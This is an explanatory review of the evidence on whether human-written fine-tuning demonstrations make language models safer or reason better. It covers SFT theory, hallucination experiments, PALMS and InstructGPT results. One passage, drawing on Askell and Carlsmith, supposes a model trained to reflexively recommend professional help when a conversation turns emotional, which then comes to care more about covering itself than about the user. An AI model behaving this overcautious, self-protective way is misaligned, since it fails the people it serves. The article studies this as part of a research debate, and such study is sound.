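# Human-written demonstrations in fine-tuning: the evidence on model safety and reasoning

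## What human-written demonstrations are and what is claimed for them

A language model is a program that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Developers turn a model into an assistant partly by training it to imitate examples. Each example, or demonstration, pairs a prompt with a complete answer, and the developer adjusts the model to give that answer a higher probability. Researchers call this supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A demonstration is human-written if a person composed the answer. A model's draft that a person approved or corrected is not human-written in this sense, though people often use the term for both.

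Some people want developers to commission many more human-written answers, particularly on moral and safety questions. They claim that training on these answers makes models safer, and does so better than training on another model's answers. They sometimes also claim that it makes a model's behavior robust or its reasoning sound. These claims are separate, and a study that supports one may be irrelevant to the others.

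### The training stages

Suppose a man tells an assistant that his former girlfriend has moved and blocked his number, and asks how to work out her new address from the photos she posts. A person with time to think might write: "I won't help you find where she lives. She has cut off contact, and turning up would probably frighten her, whatever you intend. If you need to settle something with her about money or a child, a lawyer can contact her without giving you her address." The reply refuses, explains why, and offers another way to serve the one legitimate purpose he might have.

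Before a model is trained to give answers of this kind, the developer pretrains it to predict billions or trillions of pieces of existing text. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the field. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025; current version November 2026) gives the example of a base model that receives "What is the capital of France?" and continues with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Given the man's message, a base model might produce more messages like it, or a stranger's tips on reading street signs.

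In SFT, the developer trains the base model on prompts paired with answers, and the careful reply above could be one such answer. The answers can come from people or models, according to *Fixing It in Post* (2025), a comparison of post-training datasets. OpenAI began fine-tuning InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, on answers that hired labelers wrote.

In preference training, the model produces two replies to the man, say the careful one and a bare "I can't help with that", and a person or another model picks the better one. In the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer fits a reward model to many such choices. The reward model scores each reply, and the difference between two scores determines the predicted chance that a judge prefers the higher-scoring one. A difference of 1 corresponds to about 73 per cent. The language model then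 writes new replies, and the developer adjusts it towards those that score well. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, describes a shorter route, direct preference optimization, which trains on the preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards usually comes last. A program checks the model's output, for instance by running code or comparing a number with the known solution, and the developer rewards outputs that pass. No such program exists for the reply to the man, so training for that reply depends mainly on the demonstrations and the preference judgements, or on an AI judge that scores replies against written criteria.

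Real pipelines are less orderly. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning on language models, reports that developers often skip preference training for reasoning and agent work. Lambert describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek built R1 by alternating SFT and reinforcement learning: a first round of SFT, large-scale reinforcement learning, a second round of SFT on about 800,000 examples, then more reinforcement learning. Because several other stages also affect a finished model's safety, that safety is weak evidence about the demonstrations used to train it.

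### What SFT rewards

SFT uses the same measure of error as pretraining, with one change that Lambert describes. The developer masks the prompt, so that the model gets no credit for predicting the user's words and learns only from the answer. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, the loss is the negative log-probability of the answer:

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

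Each term uses the probability the model assigns to the next token of the written answer, given the prompt and the answer so far. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the sum.

The answer "I must decline" has three tokens if each word counts as one. Suppose the model gives "I" a probability of 0.5, "must" 0.2 and "decline" 0.9. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 1.61 and 0.11, which add up to a total loss of 2.41, or a mean of 0.80 per token. Raising *e* to the power of that mean gives a perplexity of 2.23. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts the text. Here, the model's uncertainty at each step was roughly equivalent to an even choice among 2.23 tokens. If the model predicted a text perfectly, the perplexity would be 1. Because perplexity is based on the average loss per token, it can be used to compare long answers with short ones.

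Two thirds of the loss in this example comes from the word "must", where the model would probably have written something else. Doubling its probability to 0.4 would lower the total loss to 1.71 and the perplexity to 1.77, whereas making "decline" certain would reduce the loss by only 0.11. So SFT has the most to correct where the author's wording is unlike the model's own. The formula has no term for who the author was, or for whether the words express a moral reason or a turn of phrase, so human authorship can affect the loss only through the choice of tokens.

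The formula also treats one answer as the target, which doesn't suit moral questions well. There are many good replies to the man in the example. BlueDot Impact, which teaches AI safety courses, points out that SFT can penalise a model for a correct response that differs from the one in the dataset. A 2026 statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), lists safety, politeness and tone among the properties that are hard to specify as a single correct response, and gives this as a reason for preference training. More numerous and varied demonstrations would reduce the problem but would cost more to produce.

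### Who wrote the answer

Hugging Face's *No Robots* is easier than most datasets to classify as human-written. It contains 10,000 instructions and demonstrations by skilled annotators, and its description opens with the statement that the data "wasn't generated by GPTs".

Human-edited answers begin as a model's draft. *SFT*, a documentation page from the training-data company Scale AI, shows that they can be hard to tell apart from human-written ones. The page describes tasks that contain a prompt, a model's response and a human-written "optimal response", but its worked sample stores the better answer as a "rewrite" attached to the model's response. In the sample, a user asks how to bake a raspberry pie, the model refuses, and the rewrite starts the recipe. The editor had to replace the entire response in this case, but with a decent draft an editor might change only a few words, and most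 of the tokens in the loss would then be the model's. The page calls data in this format "human created data", so a buyer would need the edit history to know which kind of answer they had.

Model-written answers, also called synthetic data, often come from a stronger model than the one being trained. Tülu 3, an open training recipe that Lambert helped develop, uses about a million demonstrations, most of them written by models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. People may still choose the prompts and filter the answers.

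Self-generated answers are the special case in which a model trains on answers it wrote itself. Anthropic's Constitutional AI is the best-known example. In Lambert's description, the model answers a prompt and then revises its answer repeatedly, each time against a principle from a written list, and the final revision becomes the training answer. People wrote the principles, but the model wrote every token used to compute the loss. Amanda Askell of Anthropic told Lawfare about a similar method, in which the company can give its model, Claude, the full text of its constitution, ask it to think about what that document implies for a case, and use the output for supervised learning. This is training on human values in a sense, but it is not evidence about human-written demonstrations.

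### The case for human authors

The most direct recent statement of the case is *Pay people to create high quality alignment training data*, a short post on the forum LessWrong. Its author, testingthewaters (2026), proposes that AI companies hire scholars, thinkers and moralists from different traditions to write out in detail how they would reason through hard questions. The companies would also record long conversations in which people of different ethical positions play the assistant. Some of the material would go into training and some into a test set. The author suggests collecting perhaps two gigabytes or more and paying contributors fairly, "so the work represents their best effort".

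Two gigabytes of careful writing is more than a hundred times the size of No Robots. At about six characters to a word, it comes to some 330 million words, which would take a scholar who finished 2,000 words every working day more than 600 years. This is presumably why the proposal includes recorded conversation, which its author expects to go faster than writing essays.

One argument for the expense is that people can put judgement into an answer. The reply to the man in the example depends on noticing that the woman has cut off contact, and that a lawyer could still reach her. Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude's Constitution*, think such judgement also matters beyond the single case, because good judgement with a few well-understood rules tends to generalise better than rules imposed without explanation. Their example is a model that learns always to recommend professional help when a conversation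 turns emotional, even where this does not serve the person. Such a model might come to behave in general as if it cared more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. If they are right, two refusals that look equally safe could have quite different effects as training data. They offer this as their present understanding, without an experiment. Their argument concerns what an answer contains, so it does not require hiring people to write the answers. A model could also write an answer with judgement in it, and Askell's remarks to Lawfare suggest that Anthropic relies on this.

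Another argument is that human-written demonstrations would be more diverse. Moral traditions differ in their reasons as well as their verdicts. A Confucian scholar and a utilitarian might both refuse the man and explain it differently. testingthewaters wants answers that show the actual depth of human moral reasoning, and suspects that documents from language models are less diverse. That seems plausible for one model under one set of instructions. But forty writers who follow the same style guide may all give much the same answer. The proposal gets its diversity from the choice of authors, and a developer could try to get some of the same diversity by prompting several models to argue from several traditions. The post reports no data on whether the results would be as good.

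The remaining argument is that a model trained on model-written text copies the habits of its source. testingthewaters calls such text "slop" with phrases that any decent model can recognise. A related problem in the academic literature is model collapse, in which repeated training on a model's own output narrows what the model produces, so that rare facts and styles disappear and small errors grow. Lambert accepts that this happens but associates it mostly with unfiltered, repetitive text from a single model, and thinks that mixing in human data, using several source models and filtering hard will largely avoid it. If Lambert is right, the argument is a reason to avoid careless synthetic data and include some human writing in the mixture, but the proposal asks for much more than that. Lambert concludes that synthetic answers have "largely won" for SFT, apart from some of the hardest reasoning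 problems. This conclusion is about the quality of answers at scale, not whether the resulting models are safer.

Companies that sell human data make the case more confidently. Appen's *Supervised Fine-Tuning Demonstrations*, a sales page, describes human-authored examples as "the most direct lever" teams have over what a model learns. The summary of Weights & Biases' *The startup powering the data behind AGI*, a podcast with Edwin Chen of the data company Surge AI, calls synthetic data "often overrated". In Sacra's *Jemma White, COO of Prolific, on why humans ensure AI safety*, White, whose firm recruits human participants, predicts that human input "will remain essential", both for responses and for judging their safety. These people see a lot of training data and may well be right, but they also sell human data, and none of these statements comes with a comparison. BlueDot Impact, which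 has no data to sell, also calls human-written demonstrations the best kind, but it cites no test against model-written ones either.

There is a little evidence about demand. In *Why we're not founding a human data for alignment org*, two recent graduates report spending about half a summer asking alignment researchers whether they needed custom human-written datasets. They dropped their plan to found an organization because they found no need that existing suppliers such as Surge were not already meeting. This is evidence against a shortage of suppliers, but it doesn't show whether the data works.

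### Three claims, three comparisons

The most modest claim is that human-written safety demonstrations are better than none. To test it, a researcher trains two copies of one model, adds the safety answers to the training set of only one, and compares how often each copy gives harmful help. The other copy should get the same amount of ordinary SFT, or the comparison will partly measure the effect of turning a program that continues text into one that answers questions. The test also needs harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a woman asking how to keep her own address out of her photographs. Without them, a model that refuses everything would look perfectly safe. A good result would justify using the demonstrations but not paying people to write them, since model-written answers might have done as well.

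The claim that matters for the LessWrong proposal is that human-written answers work better than model-written ones, and it is harder to test. A test should change only the author and keep the same prompts, number and length of answers, instructions to the writers, and model in training. Comparisons from practice rarely come close to this. Lambert recalls that human datasets of about 10,000 examples were state of the art soon after ChatGPT appeared, and says that large synthetic datasets now work best on most tasks. But some of those synthetic datasets are a hundred times larger and come from much stronger models than existed at the time, so the history doesn't show the effect of authorship alone. The skill of the writers also matters. Comparing philosophers with a weak model would give the opposite result from comparing hurried contractors with a strong one.

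A researcher comparing human-written and model-written answers also has to decide whether to use the same number of each or spend the same amount on each. Lambert puts the price of a human preference judgement, which is quicker to produce than a full answer, at a dollar or more, and that of an AI judgement at under a cent. If the gap for demonstrations is similar, human answers could do better when the numbers are equal but worse when the budgets are, because the price of one human answer would buy a hundred model-written ones.

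The strongest claim is that human-written demonstrations are enough to make a model robust or its reasoning logically sound. Comparison with another dataset cannot settle this, because "enough" refers to a standard, which has to be set before anyone looks at the results. Evidence of robustness has to come from held-out tests on kinds of situations that the training examples did not contain. For example, a model trained on replies to jealous former partners might be given a search tool and asked by an employer to log where a member of staff goes at weekends. A correct final answer is not enough to show sound logic, since a model can reach it through steps that do not support it. A researcher has to check the steps themselves, or change a premise and see whether the conclusion changes. If the woman had invited the man to collect his belongings, and he had lost the address she sent, the sensible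 reply would be to suggest that he ask her for it again. A model that had copied only the form of the careful refusal would still tell him that turning up would frighten her.

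## What theory predicts about learning by copying human answers

Engineers used imitation learning to train machines on human demonstrations long before anyone fine-tuned a chatbot. Its simplest form, behavior cloning, is the same procedure as SFT, in which a learner is trained to predict an expert's collected actions. Theory gives two reasons this can fail even if every demonstration is excellent. The learner can drift into situations the expert never showed it, and it can learn to make statements that require knowledge only the expert had.

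### Compounding error

An imitator's actions affect what it sees next, so one mistake can lead to another. A program that sorts photographs doesn't have this problem, because a mistake on one photograph has no effect on the next. If a self-driving car trained on a good driver's recordings drifts towards the verge, its camera shows a view that the recordings don't contain, so a second mistake becomes more likely. Language models have the same problem as the car, because each token a model writes becomes part of the text it continues. If a model trained on careful refusals happens to begin its reply to the man who wants his former girlfriend's address with "Sure", the demonstrations offer little guidance on how to continue, because few careful refusals begin that way.

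Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the number of steps. The bound takes a few lines to derive. Let a task have $T$ steps, each costing between 0 (as good as the expert) and 1. Let $\epsilon_t$ be the probability that the learner departs from the expert at step $t$, given a situation the expert would have reached, and let $\epsilon$ be the average of these probabilities. Until its first departure the learner has met only such situations, so the chance that the first departure comes at step $t$ is at most $\epsilon_t$. In the worst case the learner never recovers and loses every remaining step, of which there are at most $T$. So

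$$\text{expected loss} \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon_t \, T = \epsilon T^2$$

If the learner recovered at once from every mistake, the expected loss would be about $\epsilon T$.

If a learner has a 1 per cent chance of error at each step, its chance of completing 100 steps without an error is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 per cent. On average, it would lose one step in 100 if errors did not affect later steps, but about 37 if the first error ruined everything after it. Under the second assumption, the average loss is about 0.5 steps on a 10-step task and about 2 on a 20-step task, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss.

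The worst case is probably too pessimistic for text. A model that has written "Sure" can still refuse by continuing with "I see why you want to talk to her, but I won't help you find her". Many departures from the expert's wording are paraphrases rather than errors. But a finished human answer shows only what the expert wrote, so it gives the learner no practice in recovering from its own mistakes. Ross and Bagnell proposed training over several rounds, gradually shifting control from the expert to the learner. They tested this on a racing game with a human driver as the expert, and on Mario Bros. with a planning program as the expert.

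### When log loss avoids the growth

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, reply that plain copying can do much better than the quadratic bound suggests. They analyse the log loss, which is the loss SFT uses. Minimising it amounts to estimating the probabilities of whole answers. This lets them bound the chance that an answer departs from the expert's anywhere, instead of bounding the error at each step and multiplying by the number of steps. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$

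$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat{\pi}) \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The left side is the expert's expected score minus the learner's. On the right, $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $R$ is the highest total score an answer can get, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of different policies that training could produce. The bound does not include the number of steps. The 1 per cent example held the risk per step fixed as the task got longer, but here the total risk of a first departure has the same upper limit for long and short answers.

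The result holds only under several conditions. The total score must not grow with the answer's length, as when a grader marks the whole answer pass or fail. If each step is scored separately, the bound grows in proportion to length, but still not with its square. The model must also use the same weights at every step, as transformers do, and some setting of those weights must reproduce the expert exactly. The guarantee covers only prompts from the same source as the training prompts, so it does not extend to new situations where several different values would fit the same demonstrations.

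The condition that the model can reproduce the expert exactly probably fails when the expert is a human writer. Foster and colleagues show that the remaining misfit can then again be multiplied by the number of steps, depending on how one measures it. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) finds "little hope" that an efficient algorithm could substantially improve on this in the worst case. Human writers also would not answer the same prompt twice in the same words. For experts who act partly at random, the guaranteed limit on the shortfall shrinks with $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. A developer also cannot use the formula to decide how many answers to buy, because $\log|\Pi|$ taken literally would itself run to billions for a model with billions of weights.

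In Foster and colleagues' experiments, the imitator's shortfall relative to the expert did not grow with task length on a simulated walking robot or an Atari game. It did grow on a task of closing brackets in the right order, which they attribute to longer sequences requiring a more complex expert. All the experts were neural networks, and each imitator had the same architecture as its expert, so it could in principle represent the expert's behavior exactly. This is the condition that human demonstrations are least likely to meet.

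Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, drop the assumption that the demonstrations are faultless. In their model, the expert makes a mistake with probability $\eta$ at each step, and the learner has to match what the expert would have scored without mistakes. The number of demonstrations it needs grows roughly as $(1-\eta)^{-T}$, where $T$ is the number of steps, because long demonstrations without a mistake become rare. With mistakes at 1 per cent of steps, this factor is about 2.7 for 100 steps and about 23,000 for 1,000. The number grows far more slowly, at most with the square of the length, if the learner writes its own attempts and asks the same unreliable expert what to do at each point. In tests on modular addition and school mathematics, again with models as teachers, this approach clearly beat copying when the teacher was noisy and roughly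 matched it when the teacher was clean.

These results bear on who should write the answers. A teacher model can score every token of thousands of attempts for the price of the computing, which no person could do. The closest human equivalent is an editor who corrects the model's draft from the first mistake onward. If compounding error is the main problem, paying people to correct drafts looks like a better use of money than paying them to write answers from scratch, although the corrected answers are not strictly human-written.

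### Knowledge mismatch

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the other argument well known in a talk at Berkeley on April 19, 2023 (Berkeley News, *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*). According to The Decoder, Schulman compared a pretrained model to a graph of facts, and fine-tuning to learning a function that operates on the graph. For example, a demonstration might ask for the genre of Star Wars and answer "Sci-Fi". If that fact was in the pretraining data, the model learns to give an answer it already has. Another demonstration might ask for the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo and answer "Solo". If the model lacks that fact, training rewards it for confidently giving a title it doesn't know, so it learns to guess even though the demonstrated answer is true.

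Fact-checking the answers does not solve the problem, because it depends on what the model already knows, which the writer usually can't see. Schulman and Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, apply the argument to model-written answers too. A small model trained on ChatGPT's answers would meet many facts it doesn't know. Goldberg adds that it might also learn to say "I don't know" to questions that it could answer but ChatGPT could not. The argument therefore applies to any author whose knowledge differs from the model's, and it favours answers the model generates itself over those written by humans or a stronger model. Gao's *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021) had already described how a learner becomes overconfident if it knows less than the demonstrator, and learns to act as if it knew less if it knows more.

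Safety answers contain some facts, though fewer than answers to trivia questions do. A writer might end the refusal to the man with the name and telephone number of a local counselling service. If the model has no record of the service, it may learn that a good refusal ends with a telephone number, and invent one for the next user. The essays that testingthewaters wants from scholars would presumably refer to particular texts and cases, which increases the risk.

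In the comments under Goldberg's essay, one reader objected that fine-tuning all of a model's weights could add the missing fact. Another pointed out that OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, which Schulman co-wrote, reported fewer hallucinations after SFT than before it or after RLHF. That result counts against the argument, although InstructGPT measured hallucinations on tasks with a supplied text, whereas Goldberg is concerned with questions a model must answer from memory.

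### Direct tests of the mismatch

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the argument on Google's PaLM 2-S. They used short factual questions built from Wikidata, a public database, so the test involved no prose written by humans or models. They put each question to the base model 170 times, using ten sets of worked examples, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never produced it. Then they fine-tuned copies of the model on datasets of equal size with different mixtures of known and unknown facts, and tested them on other questions.

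The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. The harm came late, as the comparison between training sets made up of a single kind of fact shows:

| Facts in the training set, by the base model's most probable answers | Test accuracy at the best stopping point | Test accuracy after 50 passes | Accuracy on facts the base model always got right, after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
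| Always correct | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| Sometimes correct | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |

After long training on unknown facts, the model wrongly answered nearly half of the questions it could reliably answer before. In a regression across all the mixtures, fitting an entire dataset of unknown facts lowered test accuracy by 8.3 percentage points, and fitting one of known facts raised it by 7.3. Fitting unknown facts also lowered accuracy by about 3 points on kinds of questions that were not in the training set. This supports Schulman's explanation, since a model that had merely memorised some locations should not get worse at naming founders.

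The size of the effect in practice is less clear. At the best stopping point, after five to ten passes through the data, removing the unknown facts made almost no difference. Developers often make fewer passes than that, so they might never see the harm. The study also tested only one model, with answers of a few words.

Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" in a dataset where half the questions were unknown. At the best stopping point, the model answered only 58.7 per cent of questions, but it got 61.8 per cent of those right, compared with 43.0 per cent when it answered every question. Across all questions, correct answers fell from 43 to about 36 per cent, and wrong answers fell from 57 to about 22 per cent. Giving up some correct answers to avoid that many wrong ones would usually be worthwhile for medical or legal questions.

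Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied what a model does when it has to guess. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions, chosen so that the correct answer to an unfamiliar question was always B or C, half the time each. On unfamiliar test questions, the model's predictions moved towards the same even split. On trivia questions, they trained one copy to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions and another to give that answer equally often, but to random questions. The first copy learned to abstain more as questions became less familiar, while the second abstained at much the same rate regardless of familiarity. To teach a model to abstain when it doesn't know, writers therefore need to give "I don't know" answers to the questions that this particular model can't answer.

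A follow-up, *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), separates types of knowledge and tasks that the earlier tests mixed. It also describes a 2025 finding by Sun and colleagues that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts, which is another way a new fact can cause errors elsewhere.

None of these experiments compares human writers with models. The closest is a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues, which Gekhman and colleagues summarise. Lin's team trained a model on text from either a pretrained model or a version of it that could look things up. Training on text from the version with lookup made the model less factual, presumably because that text contained more information that was new to it. Developers can reduce this problem and still use human writers by questioning the model first and telling the writers which facts to leave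 out. According to Gekhman and colleagues, the developers of Llama 3 matched their fine-tuning examples to the model's pretraining knowledge.

### Whether a learner can exceed its demonstrators

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transcendence* that a model's expected score cannot exceed that of the best expert it copies if it reproduces the mixture of its experts exactly and every expert is equally likely to have answered any given question. The model's expected score is then the average of the experts' scores, which cannot be higher than the best of them.

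A model that copies human answers can be more accurate than the people who wrote them if it is sampled at a low temperature. At a temperature of 1, the model gives each answer as often as its learned probability implies. Near 0, it almost always gives the most probable answer, which for a perfect copy is the writers' most common answer. Suppose each writer answers a four-option question correctly 40 per cent of the time and spreads the other 60 per cent evenly over the three wrong options. A perfect copy is right 40 per cent of the time at temperature 1, but always right at temperature 0, because each wrong option has a probability of only 20 per cent. If all the errors fall on the same wrong option, however, that option has a probability of 60 per cent, and the copy at temperature 0 is always wrong, which makes it less accurate than any of the writers.

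To test whether a model can outplay the people it learns from, Zhang and colleagues trained small transformers on games from the chess site Lichess, limiting each model to players below a certain rating. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, which the researchers link to its less diverse data.

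Zhang and colleagues' proofs also cover a single expert who makes random errors. These proofs don't contradict Sriraman and colleagues, because they assume an unlimited supply of demonstrations covering every input, whereas Sriraman and colleagues count how many demonstrations the learner needs to remove the noise.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) add two other routes. If experts write mostly about what they know, a learner can draw on whichever expert knows the subject. It can also combine facts from different experts to answer questions that none of them could, if the facts share a structure that the learner picks up. They tested the routes by fine-tuning GPT-2 on invented facts from simulated experts. When 100 experts each had 20 per cent of the facts right and made independent errors, the model answered more than 80 per cent of the questions correctly.

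For people who commission demonstrations, this suggests letting writers choose questions in their own field and keeping them from all making the same mistakes. A detailed style guide could cause shared mistakes if the guide is wrong. The results transfer less well to moral questions, which have no clear equivalent of winning a chess game. The most common moral answer is not necessarily the best, and a model that always gives it leaves out the minority traditions that testingthewaters wanted to include.

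### What experiments should find

If compounding error matters for assistants, they should fail more often as answers and conversations get longer. Researchers could also start a model's reply with a few wrong words and see whether it recovers. Demonstrations of recovery should help more than the same number of polished answers. Foster and colleagues' result implies that pass rates need not fall with length if the demonstrations are faultless and the model can represent them exactly. Human-written reasoning traces are long, contain slips and come from an author the model probably cannot reproduce, so in theory they are at a greater disadvantage than short refusals.

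If knowledge mismatch causes the harm, the harm should appear on factual questions unrelated to the training prompts and grow with the number of training passes. Answers from a much stronger model should do about as much harm as human ones if they contain as many facts that the model being trained doesn't know, and answers the trained model generated itself should do the least. If human answers still did more harm after researchers removed the unknown facts, something else about human writing would have to explain it.

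Work on how models can exceed their demonstrators predicts that a model trained on answers from many independent writers will outperform the best of them when sampled at low temperature, but not at temperature 1. If the writers all work from the same mistaken guideline, the model should lose this advantage, and at low temperature it should follow the guideline more consistently than they did.

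## Before-and-after studies of hand-written safety answers

Theory predicts the least trouble from hand-written answers that are short and contain few facts, as many safety answers are. Between 2021 and 2023, OpenAI, Google and Meta trained models partly on text that people had written or corrected for the purpose, and published measurements of the results. These studies are now dated, because most of them started from models that had never learned to answer questions or refuse requests, and they tested mainly for offensive or false text. Newer tests also measure whether a model will help someone build a weapon or plan an attack.

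A before-and-after comparison can show that a set of answers had an effect, but not that the effect depended on people writing them. Part of the effect may also come from the model learning to answer questions at all.

### PALMS

Solaiman and Dennison (2021), working at OpenAI, tried to change GPT-3's behavior on sensitive topics with very little data. Their paper, *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, covers eight sizes of the model, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. For each of eight categories, they wrote down the position a model should take. On human characteristics, for example, it should oppose unhealthy standards of beauty and treat attractiveness as subjective. They then wrote 80 questions and hired a professional writer to answer each in 40 to 340 words.

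Only ten of the 80 questions targeted categories on which the model had done badly. The other 70 covered broad subjects such as history, science and government policy (for example, why San Francisco doesn't build more housing). The researchers gave the writer an outline of what each of the ten answers should convey. One question came from someone whose spouse had hit them and who wanted to cover the scar. The writer responded to the danger rather than the scar and gave the number of the National Domestic Violence Hotline. This number probably appeared many times in GPT-3's pretraining data, so training on the answer was unlikely to teach the model to invent other phone numbers.

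The answers may not all be strictly human-written. Under the published guidelines, writers were to make an existing answer more encyclopedic and were encouraged to work in snippets from Wikipedia. Solaiman and Dennison don't say who wrote the existing answers. They also modified some of the finished answers themselves.

To check whether any good prose would have the same effect, they trained a control set of models on 100 snippets from books and Wikipedia, with the same spread of lengths. The models then answered 40 new questions, five per category, three times each. Three evaluators, who didn't know which model had produced an answer, rated from 1 to 5 how well it matched the written position. The largest model's average ratings were:

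| Category | GPT-3 | After training on the 80 answers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human characteristics and behavior | 2.55 | 4.35 | +1.80 |
| Health | 3.20 | 4.56 | +1.36 |
| Political opinion and destabilization | 2.38 | 3.58 | +1.20 |
| Relationships | 3.04 | 4.23 | +1.19 |
| Injustice and inequality | 2.79 | 3.87 | +1.08 |
| Abuse, violence and threat | 2.86 | 3.93 | +1.07 |
| Sexual activity | 2.98 | 3.40 | +0.42 |
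| Terrorism | 3.26 | 3.47 | +0.21 |

The mean score over all eight categories rose from 2.88 to 3.92. Thirty-four of the 40 test questions had no close counterpart in the training set, so the model was not just repeating answers it had seen. Scores for human characteristics improved most, and the published training samples include questions about what makes a person beautiful or likeable. Scores for terrorism and sexual activity improved least, and none of the published samples concerns either. This suggests that a training answer helps most with questions on its own subject. The evidence is thin, because Solaiman and Dennison published only five of the ten targeted samples, and political opinion improved by more than a point though none of those five concerns it.

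Toxicity scores showed the same pattern. The researchers measured toxicity with Perspective, an automatic classifier that estimates how likely a reader is to find a text toxic. At every size, the models trained on the 80 answers had lower average toxicity than the originals. The difference was largest at 175 billion parameters, where the original GPT-3 had the highest average of any model and the trained version had the lowest. The control models scored in between.

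An answer could be rated well and still be partly harmful. In one test question, a child says their teacher is touching them and has told them to keep it secret. The original GPT-3 replied that it was not for the child to question the teacher. The trained model called the teacher's behavior grooming and suggested telling another adult or the police, but it also told the child to be "very grateful" for having a choice. Solaiman and Dennison picked this reply because its rating was close to the model's average for the category, and they call the remark about gratitude actively harmful.

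The control group shows that good prose alone has a smaller effect. But the snippets were not answers to questions, so practice at answering could explain part of the remaining difference. In the researchers' early trials with answers they had written themselves, measures such as punctuation, answer length and whether the model answered the question at all mostly levelled off at around 60 samples. So 80 answers were enough to teach the form of a good reply. Training another copy of the model on only the 70 broad answers would have shown how much the ten sensitive ones added.

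Testing whether human authorship helped would have required another copy of the model, trained on answers that a model wrote from the same outlines. There was little reason to try this in 2021, since GPT-3 was among the best models available and its answers were what needed fixing. Solaiman and Dennison did have an informal comparison between two human authors. One of the researchers wrote the first set of samples herself, but the resulting model's output was substandard and tended to be more biased, so they hired a professional writer. They give no figures, but their experience is a reason not to treat all human-written answers as equal in quality.

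The largest model lost very little ability after the training. The researchers report that 12 of its scores on 18 tests of arithmetic, trivia and language were within 1 per cent of the original model's, but their full table shows 11. Another six scores moved by between 1 and 2 percentage points. The largest change was a drop of 2.1 points in adding six-digit numbers. None of these tests required a long chain of reasoning.

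The effect on social bias was mixed. The researchers had each model complete prompts about religious, racial and gender groups 800 times and recorded the most common descriptive word. In the largest model, the word for "Muslim" changed from "Brotherhood" to "Heterosexual", and the word for "White" changed from "Supremacist" to "Canadians". Two of the smaller trained models still gave "Isil" and "Terrorism" for Muslims, and others produced what the researchers call new biases, such as "Intelligence" for Jewish people and "Tomboy" for women. A single most common word is a crude measure, and some of these changes may be due to chance. The results still show that 80 careful answers did not make the models neutral about groups that the answers hardly mentioned.

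Solaiman and Dennison suspect that the answers worked by getting GPT-3 to draw on similar text from its pretraining data. If so, they point out, a developer could use the same method to train a model to take nearly any position, good or bad. This mechanism would also explain why the largest models improved most, and why the method might work poorly for cultures that appear rarely in that data.

### InstructGPT before reinforcement learning

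InstructGPT used far more human writing than PALMS. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. They screened candidates partly by testing how well they could recognise and respond to sensitive prompts. The contractors wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts, some their own and some submitted by OpenAI's customers.

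Most of this was not safety data. OpenAI told the contractors to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when they produced training data, then reversed the order for the final evaluations because truthfulness and harmlessness were what the researchers ultimately cared about. Unlike the scholars in the LessWrong proposal, the contractors were not free to write from their own moral convictions. The researchers wrote their instructions and settled difficult cases with them in a shared chat room, which Ouyang and colleagues give as one reason the model reflects the researchers' preferences.

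The best-known safety results are that InstructGPT produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, and made up information in 21 per cent of certain answers, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. Both results are for the model after reinforcement learning. The effect of the human-written answers has to be measured on the intermediate model, which had only SFT. Its results are in an appendix to the paper and in OpenAI's announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022). In the table below, the rows on made-up information and appropriateness combine several model sizes, and the others are for the 175-billion-parameter model.

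| Measure | GPT-3 | SFT only | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, no instruction (lower is better) | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Toxicity, instruction to be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Toxicity, instruction to be biased and offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |
| Answers with made-up information | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| Answers appropriate for a customer assistant | 81.1% | 88.0% | 90.2% |
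| TruthfulQA: true answers | 28.4% | 51.5% | 71.2% |
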